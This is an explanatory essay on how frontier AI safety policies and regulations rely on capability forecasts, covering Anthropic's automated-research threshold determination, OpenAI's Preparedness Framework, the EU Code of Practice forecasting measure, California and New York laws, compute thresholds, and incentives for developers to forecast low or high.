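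The current version, 3.4, replaces the fixed compute interval in earlier versions with Anthropic's judgement. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

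More can change within a fixed calendar interval when progress accelerates. Anthropic illustrates a normal year with a 9-fold increase in effective compute, from three times the compute and three times the efficiency. If progress were twice as fast, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year, and 9-fold instead of 3-fold in six months.

### A threshold that Anthropic met by expectation

The threshold for automated AI research in version 3.4 shows how a forecast can replace a test result. Anthropic can meet it in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration", which has several conditions:

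- Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate.
- The comparison covers both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much.
- It must be plausible that automation of research or engineering caused a substantial part of the doubling.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration must seem likely.

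On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces this change through the company's filings for its public share offering. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and on November 2 it added that this had already happened in the past.

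A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. That is compatible with the later statement, which is about the pace of progress rather than a single model. Zinner argues that it makes sense to allow for expectations, because the research behind faster progress has already happened by the time benchmark results show it.

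METR calculated from figures in Anthropic's private August report that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, which is very close to the threshold. In the illustration above, that would mean a 76-fold increase in a year instead of 81-fold, a difference too small to measure reliably. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its later assessment, read that assessment and concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

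Anthropic also revised the wording of the threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In July, it clarified that a case does not meet the threshold if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, so that the overall pace of progress stays the same.

The consequences of the determination are less clear. At this threshold, Anthropic plans to do more ambitious security research and keep complete records of its critical AI development work. It must also get an external review when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and omits important information. But a model is highly capable only if it crosses the threshold itself, and Anthropic based its determination on models that do not exist yet.

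Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy still contains some duties to delay development, and these depend on forecasts of other companies' models. One applies if Anthropic has developed a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic must then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Another duty to delay applies only if there is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, can make a strong safety argument. If the evidence about competitors is unclear, neither duty applies, although Anthropic may still choose to pause.

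### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a draft from December 2023, gave forecasts a more direct role. OpenAI planned to run its tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled, and to forecast future risks so it had time to prepare. It also promised to strengthen its security if it reached, or was "forecasted to reach", a high level of risk, so a forecast alone could require it to act.

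The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework bases its main requirements on capabilities a model has already reached. A model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI tests models before release and in other cases, such as when an update brings an unexpectedly large improvement. It may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

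The rule for Critical models still makes forecasting necessary, because a test of the finished model comes too late if safeguards have to be in place during development. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. The company could have met the rule only if it had expected this result or noticed the ability in tests during training.

OpenAI has also acted on expectations before it had clear results. In June 2025 it said it expected its coming models to reach the High level in biology, and described how it was preparing. The next month it applied the High safeguards to its new product ChatGPT agent as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the system had reached that level. The June forecast gave no exact date or probability, so it would be difficult to score, but it was specific enough for OpenAI to prepare the right safeguards.

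### The European forecasting measure

The European Union has the most explicit provision on capability forecasts. Its AI Act places extra obligations on developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models, which it calls models with "systemic risk". Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code for these models, requires each signatory to write a framework for managing risks such as AI-enabled cyberattacks. The framework divides each main risk into tiers and describes the safeguards each tier requires.

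Under Measure 1.1(2)(c), the framework must also include an estimate of when the company will first have a model in a higher tier than any of its current ones. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. The company must justify the estimate and explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

Suppose a company has three tiers of cyberattack capability and its best model is in the second. It might estimate a 20% chance of having a third-tier model by June 2027, 50% by December 2027 and 80% by the end of 2028. If the third tier's safeguards take 12 months to build, the company must start by June 2026 to have them ready by June 2027. The European AI Office, which oversees these models for the Commission, can use the estimate to ask in mid-2026 whether the company has started.

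The measure covers any model the company will "have", so a model counts even if the company uses it only internally. The company can base its estimate on trends across past models, without forecasting the result of a particular training run. It must give a date only for the next tier, which it may reach much sooner than the tier that worries regulators most.

Signatories must provide an estimate, but they are not required to be right, and the Code allows for changes in information about future developments. The estimate also does not require the company to start building safeguards by a certain date. It is useful mainly because the company has to state its expectations in a document that the AI Office can read.

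The Code lets companies take into account "aggregate forecasts, surveys, and other estimates produced with other providers". These joint estimates could help a company with little data of its own, and a regulator could compare each company's estimate with the joint one. But if all companies start from the same joint forecast, they will share its errors.

The AI Office has set up a Signatory Taskforce to help companies apply the Code consistently. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* lists 29 signatories to the Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. The taskforce discussed aggregate forecasts in March 2026 but does not appear to have published one since. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that at the fourth meeting, on July 17, the AI Office discussed how information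 about the real-world use of models could support risk assessments. This information helps correct forecasts, but it is available only after a model is released.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must describe how they define capability thresholds, assess whether a model has reached one, and respond if it has. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act was signed in December 2025 and is due to take effect in January 2027. As amended, the act closely follows SB 53.

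Neither law appears to require developers to estimate when they will cross a threshold. A developer can fully describe its thresholds and tests without saying whether it expects to reach the next threshold in three months or three years. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. That exception should protect a developer whose honest forecast turns out to be wrong, but it may not protect one that publishes a date it does not believe.

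A company could include the European estimates in the framework it publishes in the United States. METR (2025) has written a template that draws mainly on the EU Code and secondarily on SB 53, but cautions that the template may not fully comply with either. Anthropic uses a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for legal requirements, so its voluntary policy does not have to include the estimates it gives to European regulators.

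### Thresholds based on compute

The AI Act and SB 53 use training compute to decide which developers they cover, because capability is a poor basis for that decision before a model exists. The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its main duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue.

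A developer that plans to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens will use about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so it knows before the run starts that it will exceed the European threshold. Under the AI Act, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of exceeding the threshold or of learning that it will. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the European threshold and below the Californian one.

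Training compute is a weak guide to what a model will be able to do. Gopher and Chinchilla used about the same amount, but Chinchilla was clearly better. Improvements after pretraining can also make a small model more capable than its compute suggests. Training methods get more efficient too. If efficiency triples every year, as in Anthropic's illustration, after two years a developer could match a model trained at the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold using only 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

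A fixed threshold also covers more and more models that are no longer near the frontier. In July 2025, the independent experts who led the drafting of the safety and security chapter warned that hundreds of models might exceed 10²⁵ FLOP within a few years, although they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies. They wanted the European Commission to update the threshold, give developers a quick way to contest it and explore thresholds based on other factors, including capability.

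Raising the compute threshold would cover fewer ordinary models but miss more small models with dangerous abilities, and lowering it would do the opposite. Compute is therefore most useful for deciding which developers must make a detailed assessment. In that assessment, test results and capability forecasts are better evidence of which safeguards a model needs.

### Who checks the forecasts?

Developers' own staff usually make these forecasts. Outsiders can check a forecast only if they see it, the evidence behind it and the eventual result, and they rarely see all three.

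Anthropic's November determination is an example. According to Zinner, the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment included forecasts of metrics for future models. In its filing, Anthropic does not say which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects, or when. METR could disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact, so readers at least know something is missing.

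Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy requires the company to disclose each redaction in a public risk report and share the full text with at least 200 employees. When an external review is mandatory, the reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they assess whether the redactions are reasonable. But they do not have to compare earlier forecasts with later results.

In Europe, signatories must give the AI Office their complete framework, including the estimates. The public may see only a summary, which can leave out commercially sensitive information. The AI Office can therefore check forecasts that nobody else can see, if it has the staff to do so. In 2025, the experts who led the drafting doubted that it did. They praised the existing staff but wrote that nobody was assigned to follow developments at the frontier, and they recommended a special unit for technical foresight.

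### Reasons to forecast low or high

A developer benefits from predicting that a dangerous capability will arrive later than it really will, because it can delay spending on safeguards and attract less attention from regulators, and its current models look less worrying. Predicting too early a date can also help the developer, since investors and customers may take the warning as a sign that its next model will be powerful. A developer that wants stricter laws may prefer an early date because it makes the problem seem urgent.

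The direction of the bias can depend on who will read the forecast. A company may be sued if its prospectus leaves out a serious risk, so it has good reason to mention one that might not occur. Zinner found no separate announcement of the November determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A reader who followed only Anthropic's safety publications would have missed the determination, though this does not show that Anthropic exaggerated in the filing or wanted to hide it elsewhere.

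Anthropic's August report shows how wording can change the impression a forecast gives. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version called it "plausible" that the factor exceeded 2. Anthropic thought its central estimate, just below 2, was more likely too high than too low, so the public statement matched its best guess. But METR considered "roughly two" more informative, and readers of the public version could not have known how close the estimate was to 2.

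Anthropic also has a commercial incentive to predict that its competitors will catch up soon. Under version 3.4, its duty to delay when it is in the lead ends if it no longer believes that lead is significant. An honest company may well make the same prediction, since leads are often short.

A single wrong forecast is weak evidence of bias, but a regulator could find stronger evidence by comparing many forecasts with what happened. Suppose ten companies each give a 10% chance of reaching their next risk tier within a year. On average, one of them should reach it. If five do, the forecasts were probably too low, because five or more would reach it only about once in 600 times if the forecasts were accurate and independent. The evidence is weaker if the companies shared a forecast or if one discovery helped them all.

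To make such a comparison, the regulator would have to keep each company's original estimate and the tier's definition at the time. Otherwise a company could revise the definition, as Anthropic did twice in 2026 with its threshold for automated research, and nobody could tell whether its earlier forecast had come true.
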